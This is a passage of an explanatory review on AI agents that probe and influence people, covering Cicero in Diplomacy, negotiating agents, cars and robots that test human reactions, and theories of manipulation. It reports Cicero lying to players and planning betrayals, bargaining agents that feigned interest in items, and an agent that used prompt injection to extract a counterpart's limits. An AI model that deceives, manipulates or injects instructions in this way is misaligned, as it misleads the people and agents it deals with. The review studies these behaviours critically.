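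Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considers how a message will affect moves in the current turn, but not how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. They also say that the way they represented intents limited Cicero's ability to ask questions or reveal information strategically.

Cicero adapts to individuals more than Pluribus does, since it bases its predictions about each person on their conversation and recent moves. But it keeps no explicit estimate of lasting traits, such as how often a person breaks promises. Its main advantage was a good model of people in general.

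### What Cicero gained by talking

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) tested whether conversation helped Cicero win. It first used 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four couldn't. In some games, the three sent random messages copied from old human games. Compared with these, the most useful kind of real message gained an estimated 0.2 supply centres (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

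When Bakhtin and colleagues had experts rate Cicero's messages in 126 situations, the experts judged 93% of them consistent with Cicero's plan for its next moves. But the plan can change several times before the turn ends, so a message that was accurate when Cicero sent it may not match what Cicero does. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said of Cicero's messages, "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." Given the experts' ratings, that seems too harsh as a description of single messages.

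Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games between Cicero and people, with two to four people in each game and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it had been no better than the people. The final positions are stronger evidence of Cicero's skill. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0. As Turkey, the averages were 6.9 and 1.1. People came close only as Italy, with an average of 3.9 against Cicero's 4.1.

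Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered their planned moves. They also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral. Software extracted promises and suggestions from the messages and compared them with the final moves. It counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken promise | Persuasion attempts that worked | Messages the sender marked as lies |
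|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% | not recorded |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% | 2.0% |

People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. Distrust may explain part of this gap, because the players knew that a computer was taking part and may have doubted messages that seemed to come from it. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that they told each other.

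The figures for broken promises are less reliable. Only about half of the messages the software flagged contained a broken promise, and it missed about three in ten of all the messages that contained one. The comparison between Cicero and people is also based on just 53 flagged messages from Cicero to people and 35 between people.

If Cicero won mainly by choosing good moves, it had little to gain from asking better questions, though a program that relied more on alliances might gain more. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 human games with eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics more often tended to gain more supply centres in the same year, and the link was strongest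 for discussing moves. The tactics may not have caused the gains, since a player who is doing well may have more to negotiate about.

Three small language models also wrote replies at 1,000 points in these games. Their mix of tactics differed from people's but became more similar after further training on messages from successful players. They wrote only single replies and didn't play the games, so the results don't show whether a more human mix of tactics wins. The eight tactics studied didn't include asking a question or making an offer to learn about the other player. The closest was sharing information about third parties. The study therefore can't show how often good players probe or whether probing helps them.

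### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero sometimes failed to follow through because it changed its mind, but that it "does not intentionally lie". Brown described a looser standard in remarks quoted by Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans*. He said the team filtered out "the most extreme forms of deception", but the program would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

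Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the records of Cicero's games and concluded instead that Cicero was "an expert liar". In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England through the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. They argue that Cicero hadn't just changed its mind, because it planned the attack before it made the promise. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it. When a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

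Cicero's design suggests how this could happen despite its makers' efforts to keep it honest. Its planning produced only the intent for the current turn. Intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people, so a promise to defend someone next year didn't reflect any plan to do so. The filters also removed messages that would weaken Cicero's position, which would have included a truthful warning to England but not a reassuring promise. Cicero could therefore send useful falsehoods even though nobody had programmed it to lie. The girlfriend story had nothing to do with strategy, and was probably the kind of thing people write when they come back to a game.

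The two sets of findings are compatible. Park and colleagues' examples refute Meta's stronger claims, such as one researcher's statement that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". But a handful of examples can't show how often Cicero misled people, or whether it did so more often than human players did. The best evidence on that question is Wongkamjan and colleagues' count, in which Cicero broke promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to each other.

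### People who know that they are playing a machine

In the 2022 league, Cicero's opponents weren't told it was a program until the research was over, and only one is known to have voiced a suspicion. Patrick was also designed to look human, sometimes pausing as if facing a difficult decision or imitating the reckless play of someone upset by a run of bad luck. Paterson and Sanders's discussion of ethics covers the low stakes and the release of their data, but not whether to tell the other players they were playing a program.

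The people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games did know, and they lied to Cicero more than to each other. Of the 5,151 messages they sent to Cicero, they marked 273 as lies, or 5.3%. Of the 2,276 they sent to each other, they marked 45, or 2.0%. (The paper gives the rates as 3.7% and 0.6%, but it divides both counts by the total number of messages that people sent, which exaggerates the difference.)

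Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more because they believed that Cicero doesn't hold grudges. That would make sense, since someone who expects no punishment has less reason to be honest. Kramár and colleagues (2022) found that programs playing Diplomacy against each other gained an advantage by breaking agreements, but a much smaller one when the other programs punished them for it. Honesty has a similar weakness, according to The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*. It works well in the game, but not if your opponents know that you will never betray them.

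Another possible explanation is that people may lie more to whoever is winning, and Cicero was usually the strongest player on the board. It's also unclear how well the players could tell which opponents were programs. Their average score for identifying Cicero rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But if the score was calculated in the usual way, a player who labelled every opponent a program would have got about 0.8, because about two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero. A cleaner test would disclose the same program's identity in some games and not in others.

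The programs won these matches even though their opponents knew a program was playing. The poker professionals had days to study theirs, but its strategy was close to equilibrium and gave them little to exploit. Cicero lacked this protection and still won most of its games. Its opponents had only ten minutes to negotiate each turn, and they might have done better with more time to compare what Cicero said with what it did.

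The change in behaviour matters more for a program that depends on a model of people. Cicero learned to predict people from games they played with each other. If people lie more than twice as often to an opponent they know is a program, a model trained on those games will underestimate how often they lie to it. Probing people who think they are playing a person has the same problem, because they may react differently once they know they are playing a program.

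## Experiments with negotiating agents

A Diplomacy program can check what people say against where their armies go, but someone haggling over a used car has little to go on except the other side's offers and what they say about them. A negotiator would like to know the other side's limit (the worst terms they would accept), which issues matter most to them, and how urgently they need a deal. Both sides could gain by sharing this information, but Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* that people hold it back because the other side could exploit it. A negotiating program therefore has to infer it, and one way is to make an offer and see how the other side responds.

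### Offers as questions

Suppose a seller thinks a buyer's limit is between $6,000 and $10,000, and asks for $8,000. If the buyer accepts, the limit must be at least $8,000, but the deal is done, so the seller can use this knowledge only if the two meet again. If the buyer refuses, the limit is probably below $8,000. If the buyer also offers $6,500, the seller can narrow the range to between $6,500 and $8,000, because a sensible buyer never offers more than their limit.

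The bottom of that range is more reliable than the top. A buyer who can't afford $6,500 takes a risk by offering it, because the seller could accept. But a buyer can refuse $8,000 without committing to anything, and as with the repeated prices earlier, one who would pay $9,000 may refuse it in the hope of a better offer.

The pace of concessions gives a clue about patience. According to Baarslag and colleagues, many programs lower their demands on a fixed schedule. In its simplest form, the target at time t is

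u(t) = P_min + (P_max − P_min)(1 − t^(1/e)),

where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and P_max and P_min are the most and least the program will aim for. The number e sets the pace. Halfway to the deadline, a negotiator with e = 0.2 has made only 3% of their total concession, while one with e = 5 has made 87%. A program that has seen a few offers can look for the values of e and P_min that fit them best, then predict how far the other side will eventually go. This technique is called non-linear regression. It works only if the other side really follows a schedule of this kind.

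### Learning priorities from a counter-offer

Bayes' rule is the survey's most prominent probabilistic method. Like regression, it can start without records of past negotiations and improve with each offer. The survey's two other main methods, kernel density estimation and artificial neural networks, usually need such records. Kernel density estimation turns each past observation, such as a price that someone accepted, into a small hump on a graph, then adds up the humps to estimate how likely each price is. An artificial neural network learns from examples to make predictions, such as the next offer based on previous ones.

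Bayes' rule can show which of two issues matters more. Most programs assume that a deal's value to someone is a weighted sum of its parts. For a customer ordering a table, this might be

u = w_price × (score for price) + w_speed × (score for delivery),

with weights that add up to 1. Suppose the workshop thinks the customer is equally likely to be price-minded, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, or speed-minded, with the weights reversed. It can afford either a 15% discount or fast delivery, but not both. Each scores 0.8 on its own issue, and the usual price and delivery time score 0. The discount is then worth 0.56 to a price-minded customer and 0.24 to a speed-minded one. For fast delivery the figures are the other way round. If customers can get 0.5 elsewhere, each type will accept only the concession that suits them.

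The workshop opens with the usual price and delivery time. The customer asks for 40% off and doesn't mention delivery. Suppose 80% of price-minded customers would reply this way, and so would 20% of speed-minded ones, perhaps to hide that they are in a hurry. The probability that the customer is price-minded rises from 50% to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%.

If the workshop earns $300 from either deal and can make only one more offer, the counter-offer raises its expected earnings by $90, from $150 by guessing to $240.

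The opening offer was a probing move, since neither type would have accepted it. The risk is that the customer leaves instead of replying. If 10% of customers leave, the workshop averages $216, still better than guessing. The workshop should skip the probe if more than 37.5% would leave.

A second demand for a discount would raise the probability to 94% if it were independent of the first. But a customer who is hiding their hurry will probably keep hiding it, so the program may learn almost nothing from the repetition. The number of possibilities also grows quickly. With three possible sets of preferences on each of ten issues, a program has 59,049 combinations to consider. Programs can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, but Baarslag and colleagues note that two people may exchange as few as ten. A program bargaining with a person therefore can't use many offers just to gather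 information.

### Learning from other people's negotiations

Oshrat, Lin and Kraus (2009) dealt with this shortage by building an agent that learned mainly from records of other people's negotiations. It was designed to negotiate with each person only once, and used the records to estimate which offers a new person would accept. People could agree on some issues and leave others open, or walk away.

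Baarslag and colleagues cite this work among experiments in which agents with opponent models reached more efficient outcomes than human negotiators. They also note that the agent used its opponent model to increase the two sides' combined gains, not just its own. The agent inferred what people wanted but didn't choose its offers to test them.

Kraus and colleagues later studied games in which players could reveal private information before bargaining. Their agent, which used a model of how people respond to such disclosures, earned more than people did and was more likely to reach agreement. A player who reveals information also gives up an advantage, but does so openly, unlike a player who makes an offer as a test.

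### Agents that learned to feign interest

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to bargain with people in ordinary English. The two sides had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each side, but each side saw only its own values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

The first agent learned from 5,808 conversations to imitate people. It was fluent but gave in too easily. The researchers improved on it with reinforcement learning, using a fixed copy of the imitator as the practice partner, and with planning. When planning, the agent drafted ten candidates for each message, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each candidate, and sent the one with the highest average score.

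Some of the improved agents used a trick that nobody had programmed. In one conversation, the agent valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at zero. It asked for the hats and all four books, and offered the person only the ball. When the person refused, the agent conceded the books and asked for just the hats. The person agreed. The agent scored the maximum 10 points and the person scored 6.

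Asking for the books misled the person about what the agent wanted, so giving them up looked like a concession. If the person had known the agent cared only about hats, they might have insisted on keeping one, which would have given them 8 points and the agent 5. Feigned interest is closer to a bluff than to a probe, because it would work just as well if the agent learned nothing. The section on manipulation covers whether it is wrong.

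A demand for nearly everything hides which items the agent wants, and the person's objection may show which ones they want. If they object to losing the books, the agent can give those up without losing points. If they object to losing the hats, the negotiation will probably be harder. In the actual conversation, the person replied that the ball was worth nothing to them, but it was worth 2 points, as much as a hat, so they were misleading the agent too.

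The rest of each simulated conversation depends on the reply to the agent's message, so the agents' planning could in principle favour a message because it draws out a useful reply. Lewis and colleagues didn't test whether this happened. They report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but don't say how often it occurred or how many points it earned.

They did measure how people fared against each agent. The scores in the table count a failure to agree as zero.

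| Who negotiated with the person | Their average score | The person's average score | Conversations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Agent with reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Agent with planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Agent with both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |
| Another person (training conversations) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 80.1% |

The agent with both improvements was the only one to outscore the people it faced, but mostly because those people scored so poorly. It earned slightly less than the imitator had earned against people. When it reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points to the person's 7.1, but more than four in ten conversations ended without one. Against the imitator, it had reached a deal 94.4% of the time and averaged 8.3 points. When the agent repeated a demand, the imitator gave in, but people often preferred to get nothing.

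A program can lose deals this way when it practises on a model of people that leaves out resentment. Lewis and colleagues attribute the lost deals to aggressive bargaining in general, so the figures don't show that feigned interest itself drove people away. People also had little money to lose by walking away. The workers who supplied the training conversations earned 15 cents for each one, plus 5 cents for a perfect score. People might put up with more from an opponent if a car or a salary were at stake.

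The researchers told participants that they were dealing with another person, and few seemed to realise otherwise. The researchers didn't ask participants how much they trusted the agent.

### Language models that bargain with each other

Newer negotiators are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues at MIT organised a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), in which 253 people wrote instructions for such agents. The agents then bargained with each other. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, they negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the final dataset contains more than 180,000.

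For that analysis, a language model rated each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Dominant agents asked more direct questions, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggest may have helped them gather information. But in deals over several issues, an agent rated 100 for dominance earned only about 41 points more than one rated 0, and a typical deal was worth roughly 1,800. When failed negotiations counted as zero, dominance made no clear difference. An agent rated 100 for warmth earned about 61 points less per deal than one rated 0, but about 259 more per negotiation, because it reached more deals.

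The later analysis linked asking questions to warmth. Agents that asked more questions also tended to reach more deals, earn more and leave the other side more satisfied. These are correlations involving overall negotiating style, so they don't show how much the answer to any particular question helped.

Two agents were built to get information and use it. One, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, hiding instructions to another AI system inside an ordinary message. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that it sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its "best and final". The message included a promise that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answer. When the other agent later proposed anything worse than the terms it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that.

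Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other agent in the competition but ranked in the bottom 4% on its counterparts' ratings. Part of its success may have come from its bargaining style, so the researchers would have had to run the same agent without the injection to find out how much the stolen information helped. Walsh reports that the injection wouldn't work the same way on people, who would probably see that the request was improper.

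The other agent, "Therapist 2.0", used a method that could work on people. Its instructions were to build rapport, show empathy and keep asking what the other side wanted and why, then use everything it learned to get "every drop of value". It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving the other side satisfied. But the other side was always an AI agent that didn't know how its answers would be used, and a person who worked this out might rate the conversation differently.

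The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied more on preparation than on getting others to reveal secrets. Before bargaining, it reasoned through its own goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted, and it guarded against attempts to extract this plan. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for claiming value and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction. An agent could therefore do very well without the information that Inject+Voss tricked others into revealing.

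### TradeWar

In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), language-model agents negotiated tariffs and trade shares for six imaginary countries over five simulated years. Each country's urgency, limits and targets were hidden from the others. An agent's score, from 0 to 100, combined its countries' growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and supplies of essential goods. A deal affected the score only through its effects on the simulated economy. One simple agent reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1.

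Their own agent, TACTIC, keeps a short profile of how trustworthy and predictable each partner is and how readily it makes concessions. It bases the profile on which deals the partner signs, how the partner's demands change and whether the promised goods arrive. TACTIC learns by passive observation and is not designed to choose offers for what the replies would reveal about the partner.

Kong and colleagues added the agent's components one at a time. A memory of past deals raised the score from 51.6 to 55.3. Partner profiles raised it another 3.7 points to 59.0, though the gain might have been different if they had been added first. Planning and a step in which the agent reviews its results brought the score to 68.8.

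In another test, TACTIC played 20 five-year games in a row and carried over what it had learned. Its score rose from 58.2 in the first three games to 73.2 in the last three. A version that started afresh each time reached 65.2. The 8-point difference reflects everything TACTIC remembered, including which deals had worked, so only part of it comes from knowing its partners.

The profiles can also be unfair. TACTIC lowers its estimate of a partner's reliability when goods fail to arrive, but in this simulation that can happen because an exporter promised more than it could produce or because an outside shock cut its capacity. A person treated as unreliable for either reason might reasonably object, though how people would react is untested, since none took part in these games.

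### Trust after the first deal

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use negotiating agents for supplier contracts, according to MIT Sloan. This suggests that the companies find the agents useful, but it doesn't show whether suppliers get worse terms or trust the companies less.

For a supplier, the next contract may matter more than the current one, but the experiments provide very little evidence about repeated dealings. Oshrat, Lin and Kraus's agent met each person once. Lewis and colleagues scored each conversation separately. The MIT competition also consisted of single encounters, and Vaccaro and colleagues leave repeated dealings to future research. TACTIC did meet the same opponent in 20 games, but that opponent had no memory of earlier games and so couldn't respond to how it had been treated in them. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, a laboratory study of bargaining in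 which offers go back and forth, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) write that little is known about how people respond to AI agents in this setting.

Even a small loss of trust could outweigh what a probe earns. In the table example, opening with an offer that no customer would accept raised the workshop's expected profit by $66. If a returning customer is worth $2,000 in later orders, a probe that made customers 3.3 percentage points less likely to return would cancel that gain. An experiment would need several thousand customers, tracked past the first deal, to detect a difference that small reliably. Probing might also make customers more likely to return, since an open question about delivery dates may strike them as good service.

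## Laboratory studies of cars and robots that test people's reactions

A driver who wants to change lanes often edges towards the line to see whether the car in the next lane makes room. Robotics researchers have built programs that do the same, and a few have tried them on people. These experiments test deliberate probing of people more directly than the poker and Diplomacy matches did, because the programs in those matches learned mainly by watching.

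### How a car tests a driver

The best-known method comes from *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016). The car starts with a list of driver types, such as attentive and distracted, and a probability for each. The model treats drivers as weighing speed, lane position and collision risk. Sadigh and colleagues estimated these weights from people's driving in a simulator, then lowered the weight on collisions to represent a distracted driver.

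For each manoeuvre it could make, the car predicts how each type would react and how the reaction would change its probabilities. It measures its uncertainty by entropy:

H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ),

where b(φ) is the probability that the driver is of type φ. Entropy is zero when the car is certain. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit when two types are equally likely. The information gain of a manoeuvre a is the expected fall in entropy,

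IG(a) = H(b) − E[H(b′)],

where b′ is the belief after the driver reacts. The car picks the manoeuvre with the highest value of

IG(a) + λ r(a),

where r scores safety and progress and λ sets how much they count. It repeats the calculation at every time step.

In the invented example below, the two types are equally likely at first and λ is 1.

| Manoeuvre | Attentive driver slows | Distracted driver slows | Information gain | Safety and progress | Total |
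|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 15% | 5% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Edge towards the other lane | 90% | 20% | 0.40 | −0.1 | 0.30 |
| Cut in sharply | 99% | 20% | 0.57 | −0.5 | 0.07 |

If the car edges over, the driver slows 55% of the time. Slowing raises the probability of "attentive" to 82% and lowers the entropy to 0.68. If the driver doesn't slow, the probability falls to 11% and the entropy to 0.50. The average entropy is 0.60, down 0.40 from the start. Cutting in sharply would give the car more information, but the danger outweighs the gain.

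If the driver doesn't slow, edging over again would gain only 0.16 bits of information and would be more dangerous, because the driver is probably distracted. If the safety score for a second attempt is −0.2, the car does better to stay in its lane.

Adding information gain to the score is a shortcut, because it rewards the car for learning about a driver even when the car has no reason to change lanes.

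### Eight drivers in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues tested three manoeuvres that a car could use to probe a driver: edging into the driver's lane, braking in front of the driver, and inching into an intersection. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone. They encountered one version of the car that probed and another that only observed.

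The probing car judged whether people were paying attention more accurately than the watching car. It gave "attentive" a higher probability when they were paying attention and a lower one when they were on the phone. The probability of "attentive" averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, but these averages combine both versions of the car, so they don't show how much probing helped. The reported significance levels are hard to trust. With only eight people, levels this extreme probably mean the analysis counted many moments from the same drive as separate observations.

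When people were distracted, the probing car returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed away from the intersection. But it had to start each manoeuvre before it had determined whether the driver was distracted. On a real road, braking in front of someone who is looking at a phone could cause a crash.

Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people would accept this, and that people "might not always react positively to being probed". They also warn that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed. They treat a driver's type as fixed, so the car would mistake the aggression it had provoked for the driver's normal style.

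### When to stop, and what to do with the answer

A car that is rewarded for information needs a reason to stop collecting it. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, use a measure called clarity, β, which approaches 1 as the car becomes certain about the driver. They prove that seeking information can raise the car's planned cost by at most

λ(1 − β) + ε,

where λ is the weight on information and ε allows for errors in the calculation. At a clarity of 0.5 the limit is half of λ, and at 0.9 it is a tenth.

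This limit resembles a loss budget but is a weaker guarantee. Li and Huang's certificate for poker holds against any opponent, while this limit applies to losses that the car predicts from its own estimates about the driver. Those losses include the car's delays and reduced safety margins, but not the other driver's fright.

In 500 simulated lane merges with no human participants, the method succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the best rival. The method had about six collisions and the rival seven, too small a difference to mean much.

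Probing is most useful when the autonomous car's own behaviour prevents a driver from showing what they want. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second but was following an autonomous car doing 20. When the autonomous car only watched, it estimated the driver's desired speed at 19.9, with increasing confidence. When it alternated five seconds of watching with five of probing, it estimated 23.6.

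If the probing car learned that a driver's preferred speed was above 23, it then slowed down and blocked the driver until they moved to the inner lane. The unrequested manoeuvre may have helped the simulated driver, who ended up going 20% faster.

Other researchers also combine learning about drivers with influencing them. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, used the same kind of driver model to probe people and to get them to change lanes or go first at an intersection. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) proposes probes that reduce uncertainty and "gently bias human decisions" towards cooperation. Combining the two makes a driver's response harder to interpret, because a driver who moves over may be cooperative by nature or may have had little choice.

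### One method for a helper and an opponent

Some situations reveal much more than others about what a person is trying to do. Someone making either a salad or a stew will fetch many of the same ingredients, so fetching them says little. Whether the kale goes into a bowl or a pan settles the question. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call such situations critical decision points. They score a situation s by adding up the disagreement between every pair of possible goals:

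M(s) = Σ_(i<j) D(π_i, π_j),

where π_i gives the probability of each next action if the person has goal i, and D measures how different two such sets of probabilities are. If every goal calls for the same action, M is zero. A situation is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold.

The robot looks several moves ahead for a path that leads the person to such a point while also helping with its own task. In the kitchen, it does jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon or water, and leaves the distinctive steps to the person. Many of these jobs are useful for the meal anyway, so they aren't probing moves. The robot is more like the Kuhn poker player who picks the most informative of several equally safe strategies.

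Ghose and colleagues simulated 30 recipes that took an average of 18.7 steps. With their method, the robot and the simulated cook needed 0.7 extra steps, compared with 7.0 for a method adapted from Sadigh and colleagues' information gain. The robot using the adapted method tried to identify the recipe quickly by taking very specific actions, many of them unhelpful. For example, it fetched an onion when the goal was a kale and tomato smoothie. The adapted method also gave the robot some credit for helping with the most likely recipe, so a different balance between the two aims might have worked better.

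The same approach works against an opponent who wants to hide information. In a game of hide-and-seek, the hider follows one of several routes and the seeker has to work out which. The seeker first lets itself be seen, so that the hider flees towards a key point where it must choose a direction. The seeker then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider turns. In trials with real robots, this seeker caught the hider in an average of 27 moves. A seeker that explored at random needed 39 more moves, and one that simply chased the hider needed 24 more.

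The two tasks differ mainly in the part of the score that defines the robot's goal, which is either to help finish the meal or to catch the hider. Searching for revealing situations is useful for either goal.

The evidence so far comes from simulations and demonstrations in which one of the researchers played the human. The researcher cooked two meals with each method and, in hide-and-seek, steered the hider along a route chosen in advance. Ghose and colleagues assume that people make no mistakes and never change their goal. A real hider could mislead the seeker by taking a false turn after noticing it appear and vanish.

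### Testing a whole group

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to crowds. A simulated robot moves among people and estimates each one's personality from how they avoid collisions. It adds up the information gain for everyone in view, so it tends to approach the people whose estimates are least certain. Across simulated crowds of up to 100, probing reduced estimation error by 29% on average. The advantage was smallest in the largest crowds, where people got in each other's way so often that watching them worked nearly as well as probing.

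They then had 20 adults each steer a dot through a crowd on a screen for 160 seconds. The robot sorted the participants into two broad personality types, and its classification matched a standard questionnaire for 70% of them. Always guessing the more common type would have been right for 55%.

Another study compared seven autistic participants aged 9 to 20 with eight neurotypical participants aged 10 to 16. Each played a similar game six times over three days. The robot's estimates for the autistic participants were more extreme and changed less from game to game. Ji and colleagues suggest this reflects the repetitive behaviour typical of autism and hope the method will eventually help with diagnosis.

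The study is far from supporting that. Six of the seven autistic participants were male, compared with two of the eight neurotypical participants, and the autistic participants scored much lower on an intelligence test. The estimates for the neurotypical participant with the lowest score were also extreme. The study didn't compare the probing robot with one that only watched, so it isn't clear that probing contributed anything.

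### How people feel about being tested

Ji and colleagues asked their 20 adult participants whether any other figure in the game had behaved unacceptably, and 80% said no. This is encouraging, but the researchers had made the robot less pushy than in the simulations. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but nobody had told them that a robot might be in the crowd. They might have answered differently if they had known it was approaching them to assess their personality.

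In the autism study, the robot probed less after it had spent time close to a participant. The researchers report that no autistic participant had an emotional outburst or became impatient, but people can be uncomfortable without showing either reaction.

The best evidence on trust comes from *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), in which 51 people used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then set up the robot to treat the other one as better. One version of the robot always followed the joystick, and another always went for the better bottle. The third began to move towards the better bottle while tracking the person's joystick input. If the person kept pushing the other way, the robot classed them as stubborn and followed their choice.

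This third robot tested and persuaded people at the same time. It valued the better bottle at 11 points and the other at 10, and it lost up to 0.32 points for each step of open disagreement. More than three steps at the full penalty would therefore outweigh the one point it could gain from the better bottle.

By the last of three rounds, 9 of the 16 people who worked with it had switched to the better bottle. They rated their trust in it at an average of 3.9 out of 5, not significantly below the obedient robot's ratings. But with only 16 or 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. People trusted the robot that never gave in significantly less, though surprise may explain part of that difference, because the researchers had told only the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own". *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*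 (2017) reports similar trust results when people and robots carried a table together or moved around each other.

None of these studies asked people whether they would agree to be tested, or compared people who knew about the tests with people who didn't. They also provide little evidence about how people would adapt to such tests. In Sadigh and colleagues' simulator, the car backed off when a driver seemed distracted. Someone who met such cars on every commute could learn that holding their speed makes the cars give way. The cars would then mistake an attentive driver for a distracted one, and the driver would have no reason to correct the mistake.

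## When gathering information about a person becomes manipulation

A poker player who calls a bet to see an opponent's cards is probing, and so is an assistant that gives someone a deliberately poor answer to see how they react. Each accepts a worse result now to learn from the other person's response. The poker player wrongs nobody, but most people would object to what the assistant did. Philosophers have written much more about manipulation than about probing, but their accounts of manipulation help to explain the difference.

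### Hidden influence

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but they usually distinguish it from coercion, which leaves someone only one acceptable option, and from rational persuasion, which gives them reasons.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, describe manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they define online manipulation more narrowly, as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. A shopping site that saves its worst offers for late at night, when customers are tired, would qualify if the customers didn't know it was doing this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adapts the idea to AI,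 defining manipulation as covertly steering users' beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them.

The main objection to defining manipulation as covert influence is that some manipulation happens in plain sight. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. The philosopher Radim Belohrad's view suggests the reply that manipulators hide their intentions even when they don't hide the influence. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that it fails in cases like guilt trips.

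Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation undermines autonomy (people's control over their own decisions). *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs evidence of it. A defender of Susser and colleagues' view can answer that people acting on false information are less able to achieve what they have chosen to pursue, which is a loss of autonomy in one ordinary sense.

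### Influence that makes people go wrong

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. Even an obvious guilt trip is manipulation, because it is meant to make the person feel more guilt than they should.

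On Noggle's 1996 account, whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer considers false or inappropriate. A seller who sincerely believes a useless vitamin pill works is therefore mistaken rather than manipulative. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which is easier to apply to a program because it is often unclear what a program treats as true.

Charm and peer pressure are hard to explain on this account, because they can work without causing any false belief or unsuitable feeling. In 2025 Noggle replied that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, and that doing so is also a mistake. But a parent who buys a phone to end a child's nagging may have judged correctly that the peace was worth the money, so the reply explains this case less well.

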